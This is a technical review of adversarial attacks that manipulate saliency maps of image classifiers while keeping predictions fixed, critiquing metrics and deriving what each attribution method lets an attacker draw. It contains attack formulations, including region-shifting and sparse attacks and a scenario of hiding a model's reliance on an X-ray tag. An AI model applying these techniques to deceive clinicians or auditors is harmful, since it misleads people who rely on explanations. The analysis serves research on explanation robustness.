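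For integrated gradients, the maps of those last two networks moved more than those of the four smooth networks, which suggests that the substitution did not weaken the attack much. The median distance between the original map and the worst manipulated one was 2.04 for ResNet101 and 1.76 for MobileNetV4, against 1.17 to 1.39 for the smooth networks. These distances depend on the scale of each network's maps, so the comparison is rough. When Myana and colleagues measure the changes in the map and in the image relative to their original sizes, ResNet101 has the highest figure of the six and MobileNetV4 the lowest.

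## The 2019 experiment on six explanation methods

Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack 100 times for each of six explanation methods: gradient maps, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. Each run used a pre-trained VGG-16 and two random photographs from the ImageNet test set, one to supply the target explanation and one to alter.

For integrated gradients, they checked that 30 steps were enough for the pixel scores to add up to roughly the class score. They learned the patterns for PatternAttribution from part of the ImageNet training set. Their version of LRP passes relevance back along positive weights only, except in the first layer, where the rule also accounts for the range of valid pixel values. They don't say whether they tested all six methods on the same 100 pairs.

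### Labels, probabilities and logits

All the manipulated images kept their original label. Each method had no failures in 100 runs, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3%.

The median change in the output, ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖, where g is the vector of softmax probabilities, was on the order of 10⁻³ for every method. Moving 0.07 percentage points of probability from one class to another, for example, produces a change of 10⁻³, which no user would notice. Judging by the plots in the supplement, even the larger changes in the winning class's probability were only about one or two percentage points.

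The logits changed much more. In the same plots, their mean squared change reaches roughly 1 for gradient maps, gradient × input and integrated gradients, and roughly 20 for LRP, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution. A mean squared change of 20 means that each logit typically changed by about 4.5. In the most extreme runs, the winning logit rose by about 25.

Given these figures, the factor of 10⁶ in the loss almost certainly multiplied the error in the probabilities. If it had multiplied the error in the logits, a mean squared change of 20 would have added 20 million to the loss, whereas the map term was about 40. The search must have held the probabilities constant and let the logits change.

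For LRP, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, part of the change in the map may therefore correctly reflect the network's changed scores.

### How close the maps and images came

Dombrowski and colleagues present the similarity scores as box plots and do not give the medians as numbers, so the table shows the approximate ranges marked on the axes. These ranges include outliers below the 10th percentile and above the 90th, so a few unusual runs may account for either end.

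| Comparison | MSE | SSIM | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated map and target, six methods on VGG-16 | 0 to 0.75 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Manipulated map and target, gradient maps on four networks | 1.5 to 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Manipulated image and original, six methods on VGG-16 | 0 to 0.75 × 10⁻³ | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.990 to 1.000 |
| Manipulated image and original, gradient maps on four networks | 0.2 to 0.8 × 10⁻³ | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.990 to 1.000 |

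Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the manipulated maps closely resemble their targets. Their pictures support this. In the main illustration, all six maps of the altered dog photograph look like maps of the cat. The numbers are harder to interpret, and a mean squared error below a billionth is very weak evidence of a close match.

### What counts as a small error

In a map of d pixels that sums to one, the average relevance is 1/d. A typical error of that size gives an MSE of 1/d², which is the 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ calculated earlier for 224 by 224 pixels. The upper end of the range for the six methods, 0.75 × 10⁻⁹, is nearly twice that, so in the worst runs the typical pixel was off by about 1.4 times the average relevance.

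A typical error as large as the average relevance is not necessarily a bad match, because a map may have a few pixels with scores far above the average. To judge a match, one needs to know what MSE two unrelated maps would have. Both maps have the same mean, 1/d, so

MSE = s_u² + s_v² − 2ρ s_u s_v,

where s_u and s_v are the standard deviations of the pixel scores in the two maps and ρ is their Pearson correlation. If both maps have the same standard deviation s, this becomes 2s²(1 − ρ). Uncorrelated maps have an MSE of 2s², and a correlation of 0.8 reduces that to a fifth.

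The standard deviation depends on how concentrated the map is. Suppose a share f of the pixels holds all the relevance in equal parts and the rest have none. Then s² = (1/f − 1)/d², which gives the following values for a map of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Share of pixels holding all the relevance | MSE of uncorrelated maps | MSE of maps with a PCC of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
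| 5% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The concentrated maps that match well have almost four times the MSE of the diffuse maps that have nothing in common. Ranking explanation methods by MSE would therefore mostly rank them by how diffuse their maps are. In the 2019 results, for example, all the gradient runs on four networks have a lower MSE than the worst runs of the six-method experiment, but some have a PCC of only about 0.4, lower than any run in the six-method experiment.

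An attack that only turned the map a uniform grey would still halve the MSE, from 2s² to s², even though the map would show nothing of the target.

The natural baseline for each run is the similarity between the target and the unaltered image's map. Dombrowski and colleagues leave this baseline out of their main results, but they plot the MSE between the map and the target during the search for several values of β. The MSE ranges from roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The higher value presumably comes from the start of the search, when the map is still the original one. If the original map and the target were uncorrelated, a sixfold drop would correspond to a PCC of about 0.83, which fits the PCC values in the table.

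Two natural maps are usually at least slightly correlated. Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, so maps of unrelated photographs often have their highest scores in the same area. If the PCC is 0.7 after an attack, some of that correlation may have been there before it.

### Correlation and structural similarity

PCC is more informative than MSE because it doesn't depend on how concentrated the maps are overall, but a high PCC with the target can still leave the original map visible. If the manipulated map is an equal blend of the target and the original, and those two are uncorrelated and vary equally, the blend has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each. A PCC of 0.7 could therefore mean that the original map is still as strong as the target. Even at 0.9, the original could be present at about half the target's strength. Reporting both correlations is one way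 to rule this out, but Dombrowski and colleagues do so only in their experiments on smoothing.

SSIM has a different problem. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues give the formula they use. For each window of 7 by 7 pixels they compute

SSIM = (2μ_uμ_v + (0.01L)²)(2σ_uv + (0.03L)²) / [(μ_u² + μ_v² + (0.01L)²)(σ_u² + σ_v² + (0.03L)²)],

and then average over all windows. The μ's are the mean scores in the window, σ_u² and σ_v² the variances, and σ_uv the covariance. L is the range of values that a pixel can take, and the terms containing it prevent division by zero.

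The choice of L strongly affects the SSIM of maps that sum to one. A pixel's score can in principle lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which would give L = 1. The added terms would then be 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻⁴, while the squared means are about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so almost any two maps would have an SSIM of nearly 1. The reported values are lower, which implies a smaller L, probably the range of scores that occurs in the maps.

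If L depends on the brightest pixel, that one pixel can raise the score everywhere else. Suppose it has 100 times the average relevance of 1/d, so that L is about 100/d. Two windows with uncorrelated relevance values, whose means and standard deviations are all 1/d, then have an SSIM of 9/11, or 0.82. One cannot tell whether an SSIM of 0.8 is high without knowing L and the baseline for unrelated maps.

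### Whether anyone would see the change

At an image MSE of 0.75 × 10⁻³, near the upper end of the range, each pixel value typically changes by 0.027, or about 7 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At 0.25 × 10⁻³, the change is about 4 levels.

The high PCC between the images is weak evidence that such changes are hard to see. Pixel values in a photograph vary widely, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so random noise with an MSE of 0.75 × 10⁻³ would leave the PCC at about 0.994 whether or not a viewer could see the noise.

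SSIM is supposed to be closer to human vision, but it can also miss visible changes. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) compares ordinary attacks on a network's prediction with attacks on a network that simplifies the colours of its input. The attacks on the colour-simplifying network often left grid-like blobs in areas of similar colour, but their average SSIM on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, was 0.963, slightly higher than the 0.955 for the ordinary attacks. The paper concludes that neither SSIM nor a limit on the change per pixel necessarily captures how visible a perturbation is.

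In the 2019 experiment, only the researchers inspected the results, though they uploaded all of them so that others could judge. They did not show the images to people who didn't know which ones had been altered. The abstract calls the perturbations "hardly perceptible" and the conclusion calls them "imperceptible". The evidence supports the weaker wording. A blind comparison, like the later one with two radiologists and chest X-rays, would have directly tested whether people could see the changes.

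### Other networks and another dataset

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the results for gradient maps on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 as comparable to those on VGG-16. That description is generous for the poorest matches, which have a Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) of about 0.4.

These runs also kept the logits nearly constant. The mean squared change was about 0.01 to 0.03, or a typical change of 0.1 to 0.17 in each logit. The network's response was therefore almost the same, which makes the evidence against the explanation method clearer. The stricter condition may also be why some matches were weaker, but the experiment changed the networks at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects.

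Dombrowski and colleagues tested the attack much less thoroughly on a second dataset. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to a test accuracy of about 92%, attacked only its LRP maps, and presented two example images. These show that the attack can work on small images, but not how often it succeeds.

### Which targets the experiment tested

Dombrowski and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations "can be manipulated arbitrarily", but every target in their 100 runs per method was another photograph's map, not a drawn picture. The photograph whose map contains a written message shows that a drawn target can work in at least one case, but they report no success rate for drawn targets.

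The experiment also covers only explanation methods that an attacker can differentiate, as a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Dombrowski and colleagues pointed out. For instance, an attacker would need a different search for methods that cover parts of the image and record how the prediction changes. Another reviewer objected that Ghorbani and colleagues had already introduced targeted attacks, but raised the paper's score after Dombrowski's team explained the differences.

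### Later repetitions

*Respect the model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) repeats the 2019 experiment most closely. It introduces an explanation method called sharing ratio decomposition (SRD), which passes relevance back between groups of neurons that receive input from the same part of the image, instead of between single neurons. To test SRD, Han, Kim and Kwak attacked it and five of the six methods from 2019, all but PatternAttribution, on 100 random pairs of ImageNet images, again using VGG-16. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) also reports this experiment, with the same settings and the same goldfish illustration, so it is probably not a new replication.

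Their design improves on the original in one respect, by limiting the change in any colour value to 8 levels out of 255 for every method attacked. SRD kept the highest SSIM and PCC. In the illustrated case, only SRD's map still showed the goldfish.

But these scores compare the manipulated map with the original map, so they measure how much of the original survived, not whether the attacker produced the target map. Methods also differ in how much their maps change under random noise. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The average PCC between the maps before and after was 0.32 for gradient maps, 0.44 for gradient × input, 0.53 for integrated gradients, 0.78 for guided backpropagation and 0.91 for LRP. A low score for gradient maps after an attack may therefore be due as much to their general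 instability as to the attacker's skill.

Two details of the setup also make the strength of this attack uncertain. Han and colleagues describe the output term as a comparison of logits but weight it by 10⁶, the factor that the 2019 experiment almost certainly applied to probabilities. If their code matches the description, the penalty would severely restrict the attack, and every method would look more robust than it is. They also stop the search when the MSE between the images reaches 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by the full 8 levels gives an MSE of only 0.00098, so the search could never reach that limit. They may have measured the MSE on rescaled pixel values, which would make the limit much tighter.

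Work from 2025 and 2026 on newer networks confirms that saliency maps can change while predictions stay the same, but it doesn't repeat the comparison with a target map. *eXIAA* tests ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and finds its attack more effective on the transformer. It measures only how much the explanation changed.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* comes closer. It tests three versions of CLIP, and the attacker chooses where the explanation should go. But the attacker specifies the target as a word, such as "ground" for an image that CLIP labels "bench", so there is no target map to match pixel by pixel. The paper instead reports the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. On ImageNet the overlap was 0.45 to 0.55, so 62% to 71% of the top patches stayed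 the same. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87, so 84% to 93% stayed the same.

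## What each explanation method lets an attacker draw

The 2019 attack moved the maps of all six methods toward their targets, but an attacker has more freedom with some methods than with others because they compute their scores differently. Dombrowski and colleagues give a formula for each method but do not work out which target maps that formula rules out. The limits below are deductions from the formulas unless a source is cited.

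### Gradient maps, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution

A neuron in a ReLU network is on when its input sum z is positive and off otherwise. Leaving out pooling, the gradient map of one class score is

h = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ … w,

where W₁, W₂ and so on are the weights of successive layers and w holds the weights of the output neuron for that class. Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The weights are the same for every image, so the attacker can change the map only by switching neurons. VGG-16 also has max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of four neighbouring values, and these add switches of the same kind.

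If a neuron has z = −0.001 and the attacker raises z to 0.001, the class score changes by only 0.001v, where v is the rise in the class score per unit of that neuron's output. But the map gains the full v∇z, however small the step, where ∇z is the derivative of z with respect to each pixel. The attacker can therefore use any neuron near its kink to add a fixed picture to the map or remove it, while barely changing the output. The attacker can't choose these pictures independently, because changing the image to switch one neuron also changes z for the others.

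The raw gradient's length is bounded, so an attacker can't make it match a target map longer than the bound. Dombrowski and colleagues show in their supplement that the length never exceeds the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, where a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Their proof is for softplus, but it also holds for ReLU because it only requires the activation function's slope to be at most 1.

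A narrow first layer rules out more targets. The vision transformer ViT-B/32 cuts an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, and a linear layer turns each patch into 768 numbers. Within a patch, the gradient map is always a weighted sum of the same 768 patterns, whatever the upper layers do, so an attacker can't match most signed targets exactly. VGG-16 probably has no such limit, since its first layer computes 64 outputs for the three colour values of each pixel.

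Guided backpropagation uses the same switches but also sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU on the way back. The signals that reach the first layer are therefore never negative, so the map is a sum of non-negative multiples of the first-layer filters. Suppose there are two pixels and two filters, (1, −1) and (0, 1). Adding a times the first filter and b times the second, with a and b non-negative, gives the map (a, b − a), so the first pixel's score can't be negative. An ordinary gradient map could reach (−1, 0) by subtracting both filters.

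Guided backpropagation produces maps that change little when someone replaces the network's weights with random values, a failure that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists among its evidence on explanation methods. These maps can still depend heavily on the image, and the 2019 attack reached its targets with this method.

PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by learned patterns, which an attacker can't change by altering a single image. The attacker again switches neurons on or off, but each neuron now adds or removes a different picture.

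### Gradient × input and integrated gradients

In gradient × input, the score of pixel i is

h_i = x_i · ∂g/∂x_i.

A pixel with a value of zero therefore gets a score of zero, whatever the gradient is. Raising the value slightly helps the attacker little, because a pixel at 0.03 needs a derivative about 17 times as large as a pixel at 0.5 to get the same score. A message would be much harder to produce across the black border of an X-ray than over the lungs.

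Which colour counts as zero depends on how the image is preprocessed. Many ImageNet classifiers receive images with the average colour already subtracted. If the method multiplies the gradient by these preprocessed values, mid-grey pixels have no relevance, rather than black ones. A colour pixel has three values, and it loses all relevance only if all three are zero.

In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient × input scores add up exactly to the class score g(x), so an attacker who holds g(x) fixed can only redistribute relevance among the pixels. With biases, the scores add up to g(x) minus the biases' contribution. That contribution depends on which neurons are on, so an attacker who switches neurons on or off can change the pixels' total relevance while g(x) stays the same.

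Integrated gradients has a similar factor, measured from the baseline x̄:

h_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂x_i (x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt.

A pixel equal to its baseline value gets no relevance, and the scores must add up to g(x) − g(x̄). Because the baseline does not change during the attack, keeping g(x) constant also keeps this total constant. If the attacker fixes only the probabilities while the map explains a logit, the total can still change with the logit.

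The integral limits the attacker further, because a perturbation δx of the image moves the point at position t on the line by only tδx, which is almost nothing near the baseline. This matters most when the class score rises early on the line and then levels off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* illustrates this with the function 1 − e^(−5x), a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. About 92% of the total score comes from the first half of that line, where the attacker's change is at most half its full size.

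Biases determine how abruptly the map can change. For example, a first-layer neuron might have a bias of −0.7 and a weighted sum of the pixels of 1. At a fraction t of the way from a zero baseline to the image, its input sum is t − 0.7, so it is on for the last 30% of the line and contributes 30% of its picture. If the attacker lowers the weighted sum to 0.95, the neuron turns on at t = 0.7/0.95, or about 0.737, and contributes 26.3%, so the map changes gradually.

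Without the bias, the same neuron would be on for the whole line or for none of it. If a ReLU network has no biases and the baseline is zero, every neuron behaves this way, and integrated gradients gives exactly the same map as gradient × input. For example, the integrated gradients of the earlier two-pixel network max(x₁, x₂) are (0.51, 0) for the image (0.51, 0.50) and (0, 0.51) for the image (0.50, 0.51), so all the attribution moves from the first pixel to the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists integrated gradients as continuous in the input, which is true for smooth networks but false for this one.

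### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Dombrowski and colleagues use LRP with the z⁺ rule, which passes relevance from layer l + 1 to layer l as follows:

R_i^l = Σ_j [ x_i^l W⁺_ji / Σ_k x_k^l W⁺_jk ] · R_j^(l+1).

Here x_i^l is the output of neuron i in layer l, and W⁺ is W with its negative weights set to zero. Relevance starts at 1 for the winning class and 0 for all the others.

Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their output values. If two inputs with equal weights have outputs of 0.6 and 0.4, they get 60% and 40%. If the first output rises to 0.7, they get 64% and 36%. The map therefore changes smoothly even when no neuron switches on or off, which gives the attack a usable gradient without softplus. Small shifts also compound across layers. In a 16-layer network, a path whose share grows by a tenth at every layer ends up with 1.1¹⁶, or about 4.6, times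 its original relevance.

Outputs after a ReLU are never negative, and neither are the weights in W⁺, so no neuron can receive negative relevance. The shares of each neuron's relevance add up to one, so the total relevance is 1 in every layer. The separate rule for the first layer preserves both properties. The attacker therefore can't produce a negative score or change the total. Under the first-layer rule, a black pixel can still receive relevance through its negative weights, so an attacker can alter the LRP map in dark areas, where a gradient × input map is hard to manipulate.

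The first layer also blurs the map. Suppose a neuron takes input from nine pixels of one colour, all at 0.5, with equal positive weights. Each pixel gets 11.1% of the neuron's relevance. If the attacker raises one pixel to 0.53 and lowers the other eight to 0.47, that pixel's share grows to only 12.4%. In a network made of such neurons, no single pixel could hold more than that share of the whole map, because no negative relevance cancels what its neighbours receive. Real filters have unequal weights and can produce sharper points, but lettering one pixel wide would probably be smeared. A gradient map has no such limit, since positive and negative contributions can cancel.

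Chormai and colleagues attacked a different variant, LRP-γ, which also allows negative scores. When the inputs x_i are non-negative, it divides relevance in proportion to x_i(w_i + γw_i⁺). If two inputs are both 1 and their weights are 3 and −1, their shares are 150% and −50% for γ = 0, and 120% and −20% for γ = 1. As γ grows, the shares approach 100% and 0%, as under the z⁺ rule. At γ = 0, the map for a ReLU network without biases is the same as for gradient × input. γ therefore determines which of the limits an attacker faces.

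Chormai and colleagues also examined how the attack changed the maps inside the network. They used principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), which finds the direction in a layer's activations that on average carries the most relevance for a class. They computed this direction from 500 training images of Tibetan terriers at the tenth of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers. They used it to split each map into the relevance that flows through that direction and the rest.

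The part of the relevance that flows through the terrier direction still resembled the original map after the attack, and over the 50 test images its error was lower against the original maps than against the targets. In the rest of the relevance, the positive scores resembled the target, and the negative scores resembled part of the original map with its sign reversed. So the attack left much of the original relevance in place, cancelled it with negative relevance and added the target's shape. This is plausible because the attack also had to preserve the network's confidence in "Tibetan terrier", which presumably depends on that direction.

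The finding comes from one class, one layer and one network. It also depends on using a single direction, because the first part looked more like the target as more directions were used. The finding may not carry over to the 2019 LRP maps, because the cancellation shows up as negative pixel scores, which the z⁺ rule cannot produce.

### Grad-CAM

The 2019 experiment left out Grad-CAM. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), a paper on generating adversarial images, gives its formula as

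H = ReLU( Σ_q α_q A^q ), with α_q = (1/|Ω|) Σ_u ∂z_t/∂A_u^q.

A^q is the q-th channel of activations in the last convolutional block, u runs over the |Ω| positions in that channel, and z_t is the logit of the class. Software then enlarges H to the size of the image.

In a ResNet, the last block is followed only by averaging each channel over all positions and one linear layer. The derivative ∂z_t/∂A_u^q is therefore a fixed weight divided by |Ω|, so each α_q is the same for every image. The attacker can change only the activations, which vary continuously with the image. VGG-16 has more ReLU layers after its last convolutional layer, so the attacker can also change the α's by switching neurons in those layers on or off.

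For the ResNet, the values inside the final ReLU add up to the logit minus the output neuron's bias. An attacker who holds the logit fixed therefore also holds this sum fixed, but the sum of the visible map can still change because the ReLU removes negative values. If the attacker holds only the probabilities fixed, the sum before the ReLU can change too, as with integrated gradients.

Resolution is the tightest limit on what an attacker can draw with Grad-CAM. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last block of a standard ResNet has 7 by 7 positions, so 49 non-negative numbers determine all 50,176 pixel scores. Each position covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarging the map to the size of the image smooths the borders between squares. An attacker could highlight a corner but not write a legible sentence. The low resolution may be why Grad-CAM matched the target square less closely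 than the other six methods in the chest X-ray experiment, though that experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### Maps for transformers

In a vision transformer, attention weights set how much each patch of an image draws on the others. Some explanation methods show these weights directly. Softmax makes the weights positive with a sum of one, so a plain attention map, like an LRP map under the z⁺ rule, has no negative scores and a fixed total.

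Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, derive a further limit from entropy, which measures how widely the attention spreads. Entropy is zero when all the attention is on one patch and highest when every patch gets the same share. They show that an attacker can change a layer's attention map less when the minimum entropy the layer can attain is higher. If that minimum equals the maximum, every patch always gets the same share, so the attacker can't change the map.

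This also rules out some targets. If a layer can't reach an entropy of zero, no perturbation can put all its attention on a single patch. But the limit may be loose in practice. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite a lower bound on the minimum entropy that shrinks exponentially as the attention weights grow, so a network with large weights might allow very concentrated maps.

For CLIP, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* attacks a map that scores each image patch by the cosine similarity between its embedding and a word's embedding. An embedding is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a patch or a word. The prediction uses a separate embedding of the whole image. If the patch embeddings come from the last layer, as they usually do, the network doesn't use them to compute the whole-image embedding. Such a map is a weak guide to the prediction, so an attacker has some freedom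 to change the map without changing the prediction.

The evidence that the attack steers the map toward the chosen word is thin, though. In a comparison of loss terms, the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack overlapped by 0.79 with the full loss, 0.82 with the map term alone, and 0.72 without the map term. A lower overlap means that the map changed more, so it changed most without the term meant to move it. This is the reverse of the paper's interpretation. The version without the map term did include another term that pushes every patch toward the target word, which may explain the result. Average similarity to that word barely differed, ranging from 0.236 to 0.241.

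The paper also reports that the altered images shift the maps of other methods, including Score-CAM, a gradient-free variant of Grad-CAM. Its only evidence for this is pictures, and it adds that these methods give diffuse maps for CLIP even on unaltered images.

There is even less evidence from targeted attacks on LRP for transformers. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a replication study, includes Grad-CAM, LRP and a method that combines gradients with relevance. It attacks the images and then tests how well the maps outline objects and identify the pixels that matter, not how close they come to a target map. Two other attacks on transformers, the one in *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (2025) and the one by Zheng, Li and Liu in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, change the prediction as well as the explanation, so they don't show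 what an attacker can draw while the output stays constant.

### What absolute values and normalisation hide

Taking absolute values and normalising, as in the 2019 attack, removes some of the limits. Suppose integrated gradients must give scores that add up to 12, and the target puts 70% of the relevance on one region and 30% on another. Raw scores of 8.4 and 3.6 satisfy both demands. Any normalised target can be matched in the same way, by multiplying it by the required total. The sum rule can exclude a target only when g(x) equals g(x̄), because the positive and negative scores must then balance and no single score can hold more than half of the absolute total.

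Taking absolute values also weakens the limit on guided backpropagation. In the example with two filters, the attacker can't produce (−1, 0) but can produce (1, 0), which looks identical once the signs are removed.

| Method | Out of reach for the raw map | Still out of reach after absolute values and normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Scores above the limit set by the weights | No general limit known |
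| Guided backpropagation | Maps that require subtracting a filter | Fewer of these maps |
| PatternAttribution | Scores above the limit set by weights and patterns | No general limit known |
| Gradient × input | Relevance where the pixel value is zero; without biases, a total other than the class score | Relevance where the pixel value is zero |
| Integrated gradients | Relevance where the pixel equals the baseline; a total other than g(x) − g(x̄) | Relevance where the pixel equals the baseline |
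| LRP, z⁺ rule | Negative scores; a total other than 1; detail finer than the first layer's filters allow | Detail finer than the first layer's filters allow |
| Grad-CAM | Negative scores; detail finer than the grid | Detail finer than the grid |

For pixels at zero or at the baseline, the limit applies to the final image, so the attacker can loosen it by changing those pixels slightly.

Most of the 2019 targets avoided these limits because they were maps taken from a second photograph, which already have the right signs and no more detail than the method can produce. Such a map can conflict only with limits that depend on the attacked image, for example where the image is dark but the target is bright.

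### Can an attacker produce any map?

The 2019 attack approximately reached many targets, but this doesn't show that an attacker can produce any map. The main theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues doesn't show it either, because it gives an upper limit on how far a gradient map can move in a softplus network. Such a limit can rule out targets without showing that an attacker can reach the rest.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* states a more general result for gradient maps, gradient × input and Grad-CAM on ReLU networks. According to this survey, a perturbation of length at most ε can change the map by at least C, where C can be arbitrarily large, while changing the prediction by no more than roughly ε. The survey presents this as a summary of papers by Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues, and gives no proof of its own.

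The two papers don't fully support this. Neither tested Grad-CAM. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. The bound in the 2019 supplement also limits C for any fixed network, because two gradient maps can differ by at most twice the product of the weight matrices' sizes. After normalisation, two non-negative maps are at most √2 apart, which is the distance between maps that are each concentrated entirely on a different pixel.

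The survey's explanation, that maps jump at the borders between linear regions, doesn't fit Grad-CAM either. In a ResNet the Grad-CAM map has no jumps, and the survey's table lists Grad-CAM as continuous. A continuous map can still change steeply, as the chest X-ray experiment suggests, but jumps can't be the reason. Even a corrected version of the result would only show that an attacker can move a map far from the original, not that the attacker can bring it close to a chosen picture.

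*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a theorem about arbitrary targets, but for an attacker who replaces the network instead of altering the image. It assumes that real data occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. Under that assumption, for any classifier and any target explanation, a second classifier exists that agrees with the first everywhere on the surface and closely reproduces the target. The proof covers gradient maps, gradient × input and one form of LRP. It works because agreement on the surface fixes the gradient only along the surface and leaves it free in the many directions that point away. An attacker who can only alter an image has to work with the gradients that the network already has.

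It is an open question whether a barely visible change to a given photograph can produce a gradient map that closely matches an arbitrary drawing, and counting the network's gradients doesn't settle it. The network would need at least about 10^11,000 different gradient maps for every possible map of 224 by 224 pixels to have a correlation of at least 0.8 with one of them. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons, which gives far more on-off combinations than that. But many combinations never occur, and only a small fraction of the rest are within a barely visible change of the photograph.

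## Moving the highlighted area to a chosen region

An attacker who wants a doctor to take a biopsy from the wrong tissue doesn't need one particular saliency map. Any map will do if it is brightest over the wrong tissue. So the attacker can pick a set of pixels, A, and try to raise the share of the relevance that falls inside it:

S_A(x) = Σ_{i∈A} I_i(x),

where I_i(x) is the normalised absolute score of pixel i. The share is 1 if all the relevance is inside A and 0 if none of it is.

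This goal is much looser than matching a target map, because it constrains only the share of relevance inside A rather than all 50,176 entries of a 224 by 224 pixel map. If A covers 5% of the image and holds 60% of the relevance, that relevance may be spread evenly over A or concentrated at one point. The other 40% may lie anywhere outside A, including on the original object.

Region A's share of the total saliency can rise without A becoming more important to the network. Suppose the raw scores add up to 5 inside A and 95 outside, so A's share is 5%. If the outside total falls to 20 and the inside total stays at 5, the share rises to 20%. The highlight then seems to move toward A, although the network is as sensitive to those pixels as before.

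### From the truck to the cloud

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced this objective in 2017 as the third of their attacks on saliency maps. Like their two untargeted attacks, it takes 300 signed steps of 0.5 and limits the change in each pixel value to ε. The steps increase the share of saliency in the chosen region, and the attack returns the image with the largest share among those that keep their original label. With ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, a value that moves in the same direction from the start reaches its limit after 16 steps, and the remaining 284 can only keep it there or move it back.

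The objective has no term for the network's output, so the search itself does not keep that output steady. Ghorbani and colleagues report that their attacks did not significantly change the network's confidence, but Dombrowski and colleagues later disagreed.

To explain why the map can move without the label changing, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured the angle between the pixel change that alters the map fastest and the one that alters the class score fastest. They describe the two directions as orthogonal. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the angle between two random directions in that many dimensions is usually within two degrees of a right angle.

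The main example in "Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" is a photograph of a trailer truck, which SqueezeNet, a small classifier, labels correctly. The target was a cloud above the truck, outlined with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. With ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, set to 8, the attack moved the highlight from the truck to the cloud in the gradient, integrated-gradients and DeepLIFT maps without changing the label. A cloud is a convenient target for the last two methods because they compare the image with a reference, here a uniform picture in ImageNet's average colour, and a cloud is usually much brighter than that. A patch of grey road would probably have been harder to highlight with these two methods.

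Ghorbani and colleagues averaged the results of their untargeted attacks over 512 images but give no averages for this one, so the truck example shows that the 2017 attack can succeed but not how often. Their reason is that the attack aims at a change of meaning and needs a target area in each image. Repeating the cloud example faithfully would mean choosing 512 areas by hand, but Ghorbani and colleagues could have used SLIC to pick a random segment of each image, or used the same corner every time, as Zhang, Chao and colleagues later did with 202 chest X-rays. The X-ray results are better evidence that an attacker can put a highlight in a chosen place, because the researchers compared the new maps with the target square as well as with the old maps.

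The attack in *Focus-Shifting Attack* (Huang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) also redirects saliency toward regions the attacker specifies while the prediction stays consistent, according to Narges Babadi and Hadis Karimipour in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*.

### Emptying a region with a few pixels

Some attackers only want the highlight to leave a region. In *Sparse Attacks for Manipulating Explanations in Deep Neural Network Models*, Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023) try to do this by changing as few pixels as possible. Babadi and Karimipour say the effects are similar to those Huang and colleagues achieved, but the sparse attack does not control where the highlight goes.

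Ajalloeian (2023), in *Advances in Interpretable Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, describes the attack in full. It minimises

Σ_{i∈B} |h_i(x_adv)| + γ ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²,

where B contains the k pixels that scored highest in the original map, or any other set the attacker wants to hide. On a normalised map, an attacker could turn this into the region attack by letting B be everything outside A, since the relevance there is 1 − S_A. The thesis does not test that choice.

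Sometimes an attacker only needs to move the highlight away from a revealing part of the image. Ajalloeian imagines a network that estimates bone age from X-rays of hands but relies on a tag with the letter "L" in the picture. A dishonest owner would need the highlight to leave the tag but would have little reason to care which bones it landed on.

In the first stage of the search, the attack repeatedly selects the pixels with the largest loss gradients, adds them to those already selected, and changes all of them by one gradient step. It stops when none of the original top k pixels is among the new top k, or when it reaches its pixel limit. In the second stage, it restores the altered pixels one at a time, starting with the smallest change, and keeps each restoration that does not bring back the old highlight or change the label.

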